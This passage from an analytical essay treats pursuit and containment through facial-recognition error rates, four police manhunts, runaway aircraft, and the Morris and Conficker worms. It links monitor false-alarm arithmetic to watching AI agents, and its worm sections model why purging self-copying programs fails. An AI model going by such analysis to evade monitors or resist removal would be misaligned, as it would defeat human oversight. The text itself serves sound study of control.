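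Daily coverage of a street also gives little chance of finding someone who is there only briefly. If a taxi passes once a day at a random time, a person who stands there for ten minutes has a 0.7 per cent chance of being there when it passes. Covering an area in less time takes a considerably larger fleet. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) cites an estimate that covering half the map squares within an hour takes about 1,700 taxis in Beijing and 1,900 in Shanghai. Even then, a taxi that passes through a square may not see everyone in it.

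Adding taxis is a poor way to fill gaps in coverage, because new ones go where the passengers are. *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024) reports that about 500 taxis in San Francisco covered 90 per cent of road segments, but very unevenly in place and time. Operators could instead send vehicles down neglected streets. *RoboSense* (2026) evaluated such a scheme for driverless taxis over one hour and found that giving more weight to monitoring did not always increase the share of streets the fleet observed. A vehicle that takes slow back streets passes fewer road segments in the hour.

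### One target among a million faces

A camera that passes the target still has to pick him out. Suppose he walks past once among a million people, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of recognising him. It also wrongly flags one face in 10,000. On average, it then produces 0.9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alert is right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

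The system is still useful because it cuts a million candidates to about a hundred. If each alert takes five minutes to check, officers can check them all in a little over eight hours of work. But an officer who treats an alert as proof will be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The same arithmetic applies to programs that monitor AI agents for rare misconduct.

A second check can greatly change the odds if its mistakes are independent of the first system's. Suppose it also accepts the real target 90 per cent of the time.

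| Share of false alerts the second check accepts | False alerts left | Chance that a remaining alert is right |
|---|---|---|
| No second check | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The price is that the two checks together miss the target 19 per cent of the time instead of 10.

An officer who compares the same two photographs is not an independent check, because the software has picked out the passers-by who look most like the target, and many of them will look like him to a person too. The second row of the table may therefore be closer to practice than the third. Fingerprints or a reliable identity document provide different evidence. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* (November 2026) describes a trial in which an officer has to weigh each match against other available information.

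### What the official figures measure

The Metropolitan Police compares faces in London streets with a watchlist of people it is looking for. Its latest available annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 962 arrests for that period. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a thirtieth of the rate in the example.

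Most of the Met's alerts are also correct. According to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. This is partly because the error rate is low, and partly because people on the watchlist were far more common in the crowd than one in a million. The Met made an arrest for roughly every 3,100 faces it scanned. If a single target passed among a million people and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the cameras would produce about three false alerts, and an alert would be right about one time in five. A watchlist with only the target's face on it should produce fewer false alerts, because the software would compare each passer-by with one person instead of many.

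When correct matches are rare, a facial recognition system can have a low false alarm rate and still produce only false alerts. In a trial between February and July 2026, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system had a lower false alarm rate than the Met's, but its only alert was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

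Other forces have reported better results. Sussex Police had 61 alerts from 180,000 faces and counted them all as correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That sample is small enough that a system with one false alert in 20 would still get all 61 right about 4 per cent of the time. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert among 470,000 faces in a trial of the Met's fixed cameras in Croydon.

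None of these figures gives the chance of catching a particular person who walks past. Police can count false alerts when an officer stops the wrong person, but they cannot count the wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows they were there.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on stored photographs for which the examiners know every correct answer, so they can count the misses. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people. Examiners search the gallery of photographs for people who are in it, to see how often the software misses them, and for people who are not, to see how often it returns somebody else.

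ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one of the best programs in NIST's July 2024 results, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found when set to give a false alarm in one search in 1,000. That false alarm rate is ten times the one in the example of the million faces. Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the software will then miss more of the people they want. NIST published newer results in August 2026. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* relays the French company Idemia's claim to have come first in a search against 12 million identities, but does not give its error rate.

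NIST's figures are for identifying people in stored records. The gallery searched is much larger than a police watchlist, which makes false matches more likely, but the photographs are much better than those taken of people walking past a van. Poor images remain a problem even in stored files. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that in at least 5 per cent of images, the software could not separate true matches from false ones and a person had to decide. Accuracy also varies widely between programs and types of image, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes, so a police force can learn little from the best result about the product it has bought.

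### Watching everyone to find one person

Civil liberties groups object to the scanning itself, however accurate it is, because a camera looking for one person has to examine the face of everybody who passes. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, called live facial recognition "a mass surveillance tool" and said it risked making London feel like an open prison. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, the group adds that the police treat millions of innocent people like suspects, that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest, and that Parliament has never passed a law specifically to govern the technology.

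In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, says the cameras are removing thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders from the streets, including people wanted for rape and child sexual offences. He reports more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts in 2025. A motion recorded in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the High Court found the Met's policy compatible with human rights law. The motion also recognises that many Londoners have legitimate concerns.

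The two sides also disagree about who bears the errors. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved black people. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist. If half the people at risk of a false alert were black, the probability of eight or more out of ten by chance alone would be about 5 per cent. If only a fifth were black, it would be less than 1 in 10,000.

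The main objection concerns the three million people who were scanned and correctly not flagged, so a low error rate does not answer it. Deleting their images is a better answer. In the railway trial, British Transport Police immediately deleted the face images of people who were not on the watchlist, and offered another route to anyone who did not want to be scanned. But the force kept ordinary camera footage for 31 days, Biometric Update reports, and investigators could in principle search it during that time for the face of someone who was not on any watchlist when they walked past.

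The UK's data protection regulator found more problems with the Met Police's searches of stored images than with its live cameras, although such searches attract less public attention than cameras in the street. It made 18 recommendations about the searches, three of them urgent, and 11 about the live cameras, none urgent, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, from November 2026. It still rated the safeguards for both as "reasonable". The government has announced plans to regulate police facial recognition in its Police Reform Bill.

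Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, argues that police must show that each use is proportionate. He says a shop's cameras succeed if they keep thieves away, but police have to make arrests, and by that standard the railway trial was not very successful. Proportionality is harder to show as coverage grows. The first cameras go where crowds are largest, and each later one is likely to record fewer new people. Catching a fugitive who avoids busy streets would also require cameras on quiet streets, and police would be looking for almost none of the people those cameras recorded.

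## Records of hunts by large forces

Street cameras are little help in finding someone hiding in a wood, a farm shed or a boat in a back garden, so police usually send people to search, sometimes thousands. Four recent manhunts, three in the United States and one in Australia, have enough published figures to compare the size of the force with what it achieved. They are a biased sample, because most escapes end too quickly and quietly to be written up.

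In April 2013, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Four days later, Dzhokhar escaped a gunfight with police in nearby Watertown. In September 2014, Eric Frein, a survivalist and marksman, ambushed two state troopers outside a barracks in Pennsylvania, killing one. In August 2023, Danelo Cavalcante climbed out of a Pennsylvania jail, where he was waiting to start a life sentence for murder. Police say that in August 2025 Dezi Freeman shot three officers who came to search his property near Porepunkah, in the Australian state of Victoria, killing two, and then ran into the bush.

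| | Tsarnaev, 2013 | Frein, 2014 | Cavalcante, 2023 | Freeman, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | Minutes | Two to three days before police knew whom to look for | About an hour | None: police saw him run |
| Pursuers | More than 2,500 officers from 116 agencies | More than 1,000 people over the whole hunt | Up to about 500 | More than 450 a day in the first weeks |
| Area | Cordon of 20 city blocks | Woodland; caught some 30 miles (48 km) from the ambush | Last perimeter about 3 by 2.5 miles (19 km²) | About 40 km² of bush searched by the eighth week; found about 100 km away |
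| Time at large | About 20 hours after the gunfight | 48 days | 14 days | 216 days |
| Published cost | – | More than $11 million for the state police alone | – | – |
| What ended it | A resident looked into his boat | A US marshal saw him walking near an old hangar | Police surrounded him after an aircraft detected his body heat | Police received a piece of information |

### Head starts

Cavalcante left the jail at 8:51 a.m. The watchtower officer did not see him leave, and staff noticed he was missing about an hour later, when the other prisoners came in from the exercise yard, Good Morning America (2023) reports. Another prisoner had escaped from the same jail that spring. The tower guard was watching that time, and officers caught the prisoner within minutes, according to CBS News.

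Few manhunts can be compared as closely as these two, because both men escaped from the same jail in the same year. The guard who saw the first man knew which way he was going. No later search could recover that information for Cavalcante, who could have walked several kilometres in any direction in the hour before anyone missed him. The jail had a chance to prevent his escape. WHYY's *What it takes to search for a fugitive* describes an email exchange showing that a guard had warned at least a month earlier that Cavalcante was planning to escape.

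In Frein's case, police knew about the attack at once but did not know who had carried it out until a man walking his dog found a sport utility vehicle partly under water in a swamp near the barracks. Shell casings inside it matched those at the scene. The Christian Science Monitor's *Eric Frein captured, ending seven-week manhunt* dates the discovery to three days after the shooting, while the state police's own review puts it more than 48 hours after, according to WNEP, a local television station. By then Frein was a long way from the swamp, and six months after the ambush police still could not say what route he had taken.

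Freeman had no head start of either kind. Officers watched him run into the bush, they knew his name, and the search began immediately, according to Victoria Police's *Porepunkah shooting and search for Desmond Freeman (Filby)*. He still stayed free for longer than the other three combined. The delay that matters in the random search formula lasts until searchers are in position, which can take much longer than raising the alarm. Of the ten officers at the property, two were dead and a third was wounded. The rest could not safely chase an armed man into thick bush, so he had time to move before a larger force arrived.

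### How 2,500 officers got in one another's way

The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the police operation in Watertown. The Watertown police had six people on duty on the night of the gunfight, and within 12 hours more than 2,500 officers from 116 agencies had joined them.

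The brothers had hijacked a car. Its owner escaped and called the police, who located the car through its anti-theft tracker. Two Watertown officers reached it first and pinned the brothers down in one street while under attack with gunfire and home-made bombs. Officers from several other forces then drove towards the shooting, stopped as close as they could get and left their cars in the road, often with the doors open. When Dzhokhar Tsarnaev drove off in the stolen car, the parked police cars delayed the pursuit and gave him part of his head start, which was only a few minutes. He abandoned the car after about half a mile and disappeared on foot.

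The same cars held up an ambulance carrying a transit officer with a critical gunshot wound. The Christian Science Monitor's *After Boston Marathon bombings, coordination then chaos, report says* notes that the bullet may have come from another officer's gun. Officers who arrived late had fired towards the brothers without a clear target, and officers facing each other across the street had shot at the fleeing car. Just after the gunfight, somebody wrongly reported an unmarked state police truck as stolen, and an officer fired on it. A Boston officer and a state trooper in plain clothes were inside, but neither was hurt.

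Such accidents become more likely as a crowd of armed people grows. Each officer needs to know where the others are standing, and the number of pairs rises from 15 among six officers to 4,950 among a hundred. A unit with one commander avoids most of this tracking because its members move together and need to follow only a few neighbours. *Why Was Boston Strong?*, a Harvard University study of the response, attributes the dangerous moments in Watertown partly to too many officers acting as individuals instead of in disciplined units. It does not criticise all unplanned help. Police officers who treated the wounded at the finish line were also acting outside their orders, and they did a great deal of good.

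Watertown's police asked arriving officers to gather in the car park of a shopping mall. The commanders were busy with the search and put nobody in charge of the car park, so most officers had no briefing or task and spent much of the day waiting. The command vehicles were parked beside this crowd, which sometimes made them hard to reach. Many officers did not recognise orders from anyone outside their own agency. Some listened to the radio and drove to wherever they heard the suspect might be. Few of them knew the town, and the reviewers thought local police could have ruled out some false leads sooner if the visiting officers had asked them.

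One of these leads affected areas far beyond Watertown. At about 7:15 a.m., commanders heard that a taxi had picked up a suspicious person with a package and was heading for Boston's South Station. The driver's name appeared to be on a federal terrorism watchlist. Officials closed the station to passengers, suspended all taxi service in the city and had a train stopped and searched in Connecticut. They also extended a request to stay indoors to all of Boston. The driver was not on the watchlist. Somebody had misspelled his name when typing it into the database and matched him with another person, the kind of error a facial recognition system can also make. During the manhunt, nobody had time to check the match before acting on it.

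The house-to-house search had nearly finished without finding Tsarnaev when the governor announced at 6:03 p.m. that people could go out again. A resident went to check a loose strap on the boat in his yard, saw blood and then a body under the cover, and called the police at 6:42. More than 100 officers reached the house within moments, and it was unclear who was responsible for the inner and outer perimeters. One officer fired without authority because he thought he saw movement. Others then fired because they thought Tsarnaev had shot at them, which the reviewers call "contagious fire". Supervisors took several seconds to stop the shooting. Tsarnaev surrendered about two hours after the resident's call.

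### The case for a cordon

The reviewers nevertheless list the cordon and the grid search among the operation's best practices. The first officers to arrive from elsewhere helped close off 20 blocks, which gave commanders time to plan the search. The commanders divided the area into five sectors and assigned each to a team of tactical officers, federal agents and soldiers. Whenever a team finished part of its sector, uniformed police stayed there to stop a fugitive from slipping back in.

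This work takes a lot of people. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts reviewers found the tactical teams that did it disciplined and well managed, since each team knew which commander it answered to. They criticized the hundreds of officers who arrived without being asked or left the car park without orders. If the same 2,500 officers had come in numbered units with assigned streets, most of the problems described in the review would probably not have happened.

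They also defended the decision to stop all public transport. A man on foot can cover only a few kilometres in an hour, but by train he can reach another state. The request to stay indoors kept bystanders out of danger, though it lasted well over 12 hours for residents of Watertown, and hospitals did not know whether their staff could go home at the end of a shift. The request may also have lengthened the search, because the man who found Tsarnaev did so by looking into his own boat as soon as he felt free to go out.

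How much the cordon contributed to the capture is unclear. Tsarnaev was bleeding and may have stayed in the boat because he could go no further. An uninjured man might have tried to get through the perimeter, as Cavalcante did ten years later in Pennsylvania. Ray Sanchez reported for CNN that Cavalcante got through the police lines, stole a rifle from a garage and eluded as many as 500 officers despite numerous sightings.

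The police then drew a new perimeter about 3 miles from east to west and 2.5 miles from north to south, according to Good Morning America. If all 500 officers had stood along its edge of some 18 kilometres at once, they would have been about 35 metres apart, or more than 100 metres apart if they worked in three shifts. That is a thin line at night in wooded country, but the area inside was only 19 square kilometres, small enough for an aircraft with a thermal camera to search repeatedly. The camera picked up his body heat in the early hours of the next day, and a tactical team surrounded him that morning. A police dog held him until officers handcuffed him.

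A perimeter can be worth rebuilding after it fails. In the hunt for Cavalcante, each reliable sighting let the police draw a new one around a smaller area. The police searching for Freeman had no such sightings.

### Searching ground the evader has left

Twelve days after the shooting at Porepunkah, more than 450 police officers a day were searching for Freeman. Victoria Police's *$1M reward announced for capture of Desmond Freeman* (2025) offered up to a million Australian dollars for information leading to his arrest, the largest reward for an arrest in the state's history. Police said they had no sign that any particular person was helping him, but thought someone might be, since he would need supplies in such difficult country. They also thought he might be alone, or dead.

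By the eighth week of the hunt for Desmond Freeman, police had searched around 40 square kilometres of bushland and received thousands of pieces of information but had no confirmed sighting, Farmer News reported. In early December they spent five days searching Mount Buffalo National Park, walking in lines, clearing caves and using dogs trained to find bodies. They covered 0.886 square kilometres in that time, according to Victoria Police's *Search for wanted fugitive Desmond Freeman continues* (2025). At that pace, searching a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres would take nearly five years. Hedgman's *Police wrap up fifth and final search for Dezi Freeman* describes a further search some weeks later by more than 100 officers and specialists, which also found nothing.

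If the prosecution is right, Freeman was not there. Eight people have since appeared in court charged with helping him. The Young Witness' *Trail of alleged hiding places, assistance to cop killer Dezi Freeman revealed* sets out his movements as alleged in the hearings. He was in a house in the town of Stanley by 10 September, 15 days after the shooting. In October and November he lived with a couple in Lucyvale. He was back in Stanley during the December search of the caves. During the search of early 2026 he was in New South Wales, where he spent more than two months at a property near Wombeyan Caves. On 23 March 2026 two friends drove him 420 kilometres south to Thologolong, near the state border, where police found him a week later.

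No court has yet tested these claims. A lawyer for two of the accused questioned the fingerprint and phone evidence and pointed out that the prosecution must prove they knew what Freeman had done. Another defendant said Freeman was using the name Joseph when they met.

The repeated searches of the bush were more reasonable than they look in hindsight. A failed search is evidence against an area only to the extent that searchers would have seen the evader there. In thick scrub full of caves, a team can pass close to a body without noticing it. Finding no trace in forty square kilometres therefore left it quite possible that Freeman had died near home, and police kept returning to that theory. They had less evidence for the other theory, that somebody had driven him away. A large search party cannot test that theory, because doing so takes detectives who know who his friends are.

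Police found Dezi Freeman after receiving a piece of information in the days before 30 March, according to the Wangaratta Chronicle's *Closure at last*. They watched the area, and at about half past five in the morning they surrounded the converted shipping container where he was living. After three hours of calls to surrender, he came out with a pistol, and they shot him dead. The state's police commissioner, Mike Bush, said he was sure that some people had helped Freeman, according to The Irish Times' *Australian fugitive Dezi Freeman shot dead after seven-month manhunt, police believe* (2026).

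Helpers keep an evader supplied, but each of them can give him away. If each of eight helpers independently has a one in 20 chance of talking in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in three. Freeman's alleged helpers may not have decided independently. A detective told the court that all eight accused had spread material claiming Freeman was innocent, and that seven of them had known him before the shooting. A million-dollar reward is a weak incentive for people who believe the police are the criminals in the case.

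ABC11's *US Marshal describes moment Eric Frein was captured* reports that Frein broke into cabins for food and shelter, and that police found no evidence that anyone helped him. A few days into the hunt, investigators located his phone about three miles from his home, and they concentrated on that area for several weeks. The marshals caught him at an abandoned resort about 30 miles from the ambush.

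The Christian Science Monitor's *How the cops nabbed Eric Frein* describes the end of the hunt. Scott Malkowski, who led a US Marshals Service team, saw a man walking from the woods towards an empty aircraft hangar and recognised him. Malkowski approached through tall grass while two colleagues spread out on either side. Three people were enough for the capture, as Pachter's theorem would suggest for a group of any size, but Frein did not know they were there and did not try to flee. The hundreds of other searchers may still have helped by discouraging him from using roads or keeping him away from better hiding places, but nobody can measure this from the record.

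The cost of these hunts is easier to measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Price tag for Frein manhunt* (2014) reports that the search cost the Pennsylvania State Police more than $11 million, or about $230,000 a day. That included $6.8 million for overtime, $2.8 million for benefits and almost $10,000 for equipment. The total excludes spending by the FBI, the marshals who made the arrest and other agencies. The Nightly's *Victoria police commissioner explains why Dezi Freeman remains at large in Porepunkah* gives no figure for that search, because Bush, the commissioner, said the details would come later.

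### Containment by exhaustion

A pursuer who can cut off an evader's supplies may not need to catch it. A clear example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union sent four diesel-electric submarines towards Cuba. The US Navy had orders to find them and make them surface. Its ships could not board a submarine under water, and sinking one could have started a war.

On 27 October, a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* tracked B-59, one of the four submarines, with sonar, which locates a submarine by sound. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard B-59, later recalled that the submarine's listeners counted 14 ships above. The destroyers dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades, small explosives meant to signal the submarine to surface.

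B-59 ran its propellers on batteries when submerged, and needed outside air to run the diesel engines that recharged them. The crew had to choose between sprinting away and saving the batteries, as in Hohzaki and Washburn's model. Meanwhile the air on board grew worse. Orlov remembered temperatures of more than 45 degrees Celsius and men fainting at their posts. That evening, with its batteries nearly empty, the submarine surfaced among the American ships.

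Fourteen ships were probably more than the task required. A few days later a single destroyer, the *Charles P. Cecil*, stayed with another of the submarines, B-36, for about 35 hours until the submarine also had to surface. Unbroken contact mattered more than the number of ships, because if the destroyer had lost B-36 for a few hours at night, the crew could have surfaced unseen, refreshed the air and recharged the batteries, and the wait would have started again.

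Exhausting B-59 also carried a danger that the Americans did not know about, because the submarine had a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Orlov said that Valentin Savitsky, the captain, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, before Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped to calm him. Other Soviet veterans have disputed this account. But an evader that is running out of air and cannot reach its superiors has little time to find out what its pursuers intend, and it can mistake explosions meant as a signal for an attack.

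After B-59 surfaced, the Americans identified it and watched it recharge its batteries, but they did not capture it, and it eventually returned home. They contained it for as long as they held contact and its batteries were low. Once the engines had run long enough to recharge them, the submarine could dive again.

The police had no such opportunity in any of the four land hunts. The Pocono Mountains, where Frein hid, were full of cabins with food in them. People allegedly brought Freeman groceries and let him use their internet connection. To exhaust the two men, police would have had to guard every cabin and watch all of Freeman's friends, not all of whom they had identified. Tsarnaev came closest to B-59's position, since he was wounded and without supplies, but the police did not know where he was.

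### Troop numbers and local information

Benjamin Runkle, a political scientist and former US soldier, compared American military hunts for individuals in *Wanted Dead or Alive* (2011). His cases run from the Apache leader Geronimo in the 1880s to Osama bin Laden. He concluded that local people's willingness to give information, act as guides or fight alongside the Americans mattered more than troop numbers or better technology, neither of which distinguished the successful hunts from the failed ones.

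The Geronimo campaign was the most lopsided of these hunts. In 1886 the US Army used about 5,000 soldiers, roughly a quarter of its strength, against a band of fewer than 40 people that included women and children. Mexican troops also pursued the band. The soldiers wore the Apaches down but could not catch them in the mountains along the border. In August Lieutenant Charles Gatewood, whom Geronimo knew, reached the camp with the help of two Apache scouts, Kayitah and Martine, who had relatives in the band. Gatewood talked to Geronimo, who surrendered to General Nelson Miles a few days later.

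Other cases support the same conclusion. In 1916 General John Pershing took an expedition that grew to about 10,000 men into northern Mexico to find the revolutionary Pancho Villa. Many Mexicans resented the invasion, few would say where Villa was, and Pershing withdrew the next year without him. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of American soldiers failed for two years to catch the independence leader Emilio Aguinaldo. In 1901 Brigadier General Frederick Funston learned from captured letters where Aguinaldo was hiding, and seized him with a small party of Filipino scouts posing as reinforcements.

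The troops may still have helped. Geronimo's band had been on the move for months, short of food and rest, because soldiers kept appearing wherever it stopped. Gatewood's offer might have failed if the band had been comfortable. A large force can also gather information, for instance when patrols capture a courier, and protect villagers who would otherwise be afraid to talk.

Comparisons of force size are also misleading, in police work as well as military hunts, because commanders send more people when a hunt is going badly. The force looking for Frein grew from nearly 200 officers to nearly 1,000 in a week in September 2014 because they had not found him. If they had caught him on the fifth day, the record would show a small force and a quick success. Large forces would therefore be associated with long hunts even if every additional officer had helped. Runkle's set of about a dozen military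 hunts is too small to correct for this, and nobody assigned the troops at random. His evidence shows more clearly that large numbers are not enough than how many were needed.

The four police hunts only partly fit his conclusion. Local people provided the decisive lead in Watertown, and some kind of information did in Victoria. But a marshal found Frein during a search, and a thermal camera over a closely guarded area located Cavalcante. Both discoveries depended on searchers already being in roughly the right place.

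### The escapes that end quickly

Counts of escapes give a less dramatic picture than the memorable cases do. Richard Culp studied national figures on American prison escapes in 2005, and Peterson, Fera and Mellow examined a broader set of incidents in 2016. In such data, the typical escapee walks away from a low-security institution or fails to return from work outside. Most are soon back in custody, and few hurt anyone while they are out. The man the tower guard spotted in Chester County is closer to the norm than Cavalcante is.

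An invented example shows how far news reports can distort the average length of a hunt. Suppose that 1,000 prisoners escape, and 950 are free for one day and 50 for a month. The average is about two and a half days. If newspapers cover all 50 of the long hunts but only one in 50 of the short ones, the published cases average 22 days. News reports distort the average size of the force in the same way, since a hunt that lasts a day seldom has time to draw in a thousand officers.

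Recapture statistics are biased in the other direction when applied to a dangerous fugitive. Most of the escapees they count simply walked away, many with no plan, no money and only a short time left to serve, and police may find them at a relative's house. A high recapture rate mainly describes these people. The rate also depends on how long researchers wait before they stop counting. The hunt for Frein would have counted as a failure after 40 days and a success after 50, and Freeman was still free after 200.

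## Runaway aircraft and self-copying programs

In most of the police hunts, the hardest part was finding the man. A runaway aircraft is usually easy to find because it flies in the open, but stopping it without hurting anyone on the ground is harder.

### Three aircraft without pilots

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an unpiloted Hellcat, a Second World War propeller fighter, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast to serve as a missile target over the Pacific. It stopped responding to radio control and turned towards Los Angeles, and the Navy called for fighters to shoot it down. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* cites experts who thought that either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver had failed.

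Two Scorpion jets caught up with the Hellcat, which was easy to see because the Navy had painted it bright red. But each jet carried 104 unguided rockets and no cannon, according to The X-Hunters, the aviation archaeologists who later found the wreck. Amusing Planet's *The Battle of Palmdale* (2024) adds that the crews could not use their normal aiming system and had no backup gun sight. They fired all 208 rockets and missed.

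The total of 208 rockets makes the shooting look worse than it was. The jets fired them in six salvos, and if a crew aims badly, every rocket in the salvo is likely to miss. The jets therefore had six attempts. Even if each attempt had a 39 per cent chance of success, six failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

The rockets set fire to more than 1,000 acres of brush. In Palmdale, fragments flew through a living room and wrecked the windscreen of a moving car. The Hellcat ran out of fuel, cut some power lines and crashed in the desert. It did less damage than its pursuers, though they could not have known it would miss Los Angeles.

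On 2 August 2010, Navy operators in Maryland lost their radio link to a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. FlightGlobal reports that it should then have returned to base by itself, but a software fault sent it north-west. It flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration learned that the aircraft belonged to the Navy.

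The Fire Scout's operators regained their link to the helicopter by switching to another ground control station, then ordered it to land. Without the link, somebody would have had to shoot the helicopter down or wait for its fuel to run out, since nobody was aboard to answer a radio warning. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) attributes the incident partly to a user's mistake and partly to the software.

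The third aircraft was a military airship that carried radar for detecting cruise missiles. On 28 October 2015 it broke away from its mooring at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army's runaway blimp in 2015* (2016) traces the breakaway to a failed pressure sensor, which meant that the fans that should have kept the airship firm did not start. The airship swung sideways to the wind, gusts of up to 69 miles an hour bent its tail fins, and the extra strain broke the tether.

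Two F-16 fighters followed the airship as it rose to about 16,000 feet, and air traffic controllers diverted other aircraft, according to AIN's *US Army Aerostat Escapes Mooring Station, Causes Havoc* (2015). More than a mile of trailing cable damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people in Pennsylvania. During the flight, Jalopnik's *The Army's Giant JLENS Blimp Breaks Free, F-16s Scrambled (Updated)* (2015) predicted that the military would try to bring it down only over water or very thinly populated land. Nobody fired at it in the air. It drifted for about four hours and about 160 miles before coming down in trees.

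State troopers then shot at it with shotguns to deflate it faster, according to Defense News (2015). It deflated slowly even on the ground, so a few bullet holes would probably not have brought it down quickly.

The airship carried a device that should have deflated it within two miles of its mooring, but nobody had installed the batteries. The Fire Scout's program for returning to base also failed. Such safeguards do nothing during a normal flight, so operators may not notice a fault unless they test for it. In all three cases there was also only one aircraft to follow, and it could not stay up forever, whereas a program that copies itself can run in many places at once and has no fixed time limit.

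### Removing every copy

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the early internet. The worm often infected the same computer several times, and the extra copies slowed the machine until its users noticed. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and sent out fixes within days, but some administrators had disconnected their computers to protect them, so they did not receive the fixes. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, was a rough guess.

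If pursuers have a 0.99 probability of removing each copy of a worm, independently of the others, their chance of removing all N copies is 0.99ᴺ.

| Copies | Chance of removing all of them | Average number left | Misses the pursuers can afford for a 90% chance of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 5 million | Practically zero | 50,000 | 1 in 47 million |

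The chance of removing every copy is much better if the removals are not independent. Suppose a single software update has a 99 per cent chance of working, and deletes every copy if it does. Then the chance of removing all 1,000 copies is also 99 per cent. Pursuers do worst when they have to remove each copy separately, for instance because each is on a different person's computer.

The survivors may also multiply. Let each copy make another at rate b, and let the pursuers remove each copy at rate d. The next thing to happen to a single copy is removal, with probability d/(b + d), or duplication, with probability b/(b + d). After a duplication, the line dies out only if the descendants of both copies do. If x is the probability that the descendants of one copy eventually die out, then

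x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]x².

The solutions are x = 1 and x = d/b. If copies multiply faster than the pursuers remove them, the correct solution is x = d/b, the probability that one copy's line dies out. N copies die out only if all N lines do, so their extinction probability is (d/b)ᴺ.

If copies multiply 20 per cent faster than the pursuers remove them (b = 1.2d), the probability that ten copies die out by chance is (1/1.2)¹⁰, or 16 per cent. A 99 per cent effective purge of 1,000 copies leaves ten on average, so it usually fails. If 100 copies were left, the probability of their dying out would be about one in 80 million.

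But if b is no greater than d, the worm is certain to die out eventually, however many copies there are. In the example, the pursuers can achieve this by slowing the copying by a sixth, without finding copies any faster. The formula assumes that the worm never runs out of computers to infect. A real worm does, so the number of copies levels off, but that does not help the pursuers if it levels off at several million.

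### Cutting Conficker off from its controllers

In October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a dangerous flaw in Windows. Four weeks later a worm called Conficker began infecting computers without the patch. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the coalition that fought the worm, who also commented on the draft, so it is close to a self-assessment by the coalition.

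Researchers detected the worm quickly with network telescopes, which are blocks of unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to contact these addresses, so their traffic comes mostly from programs looking for computers to attack. In the month before the outbreak, CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, saw at most 3,222 addresses an hour probing the Windows network port that the worm attacked. Another telescope, at the research institute SRI International, recorded a rise from about 3,000 infected computers an hour to 115,000 in one night.

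At first Conficker did little except spread and wait for instructions. Each day, every infected computer calculated the same new list of 250 website names and tried to contact those sites. The worm's unknown controllers could calculate the list too, register one of the names and leave instructions there. Security companies had stopped earlier worms by blocking a few fixed addresses, but that didn't work against Conficker.

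But researchers worked out the calculation, so they could also produce each day's list in advance. They registered the names before the controllers did and directed them to the researchers' own servers, called *sinkholes*. Infected computers then connected to these servers and received no orders.

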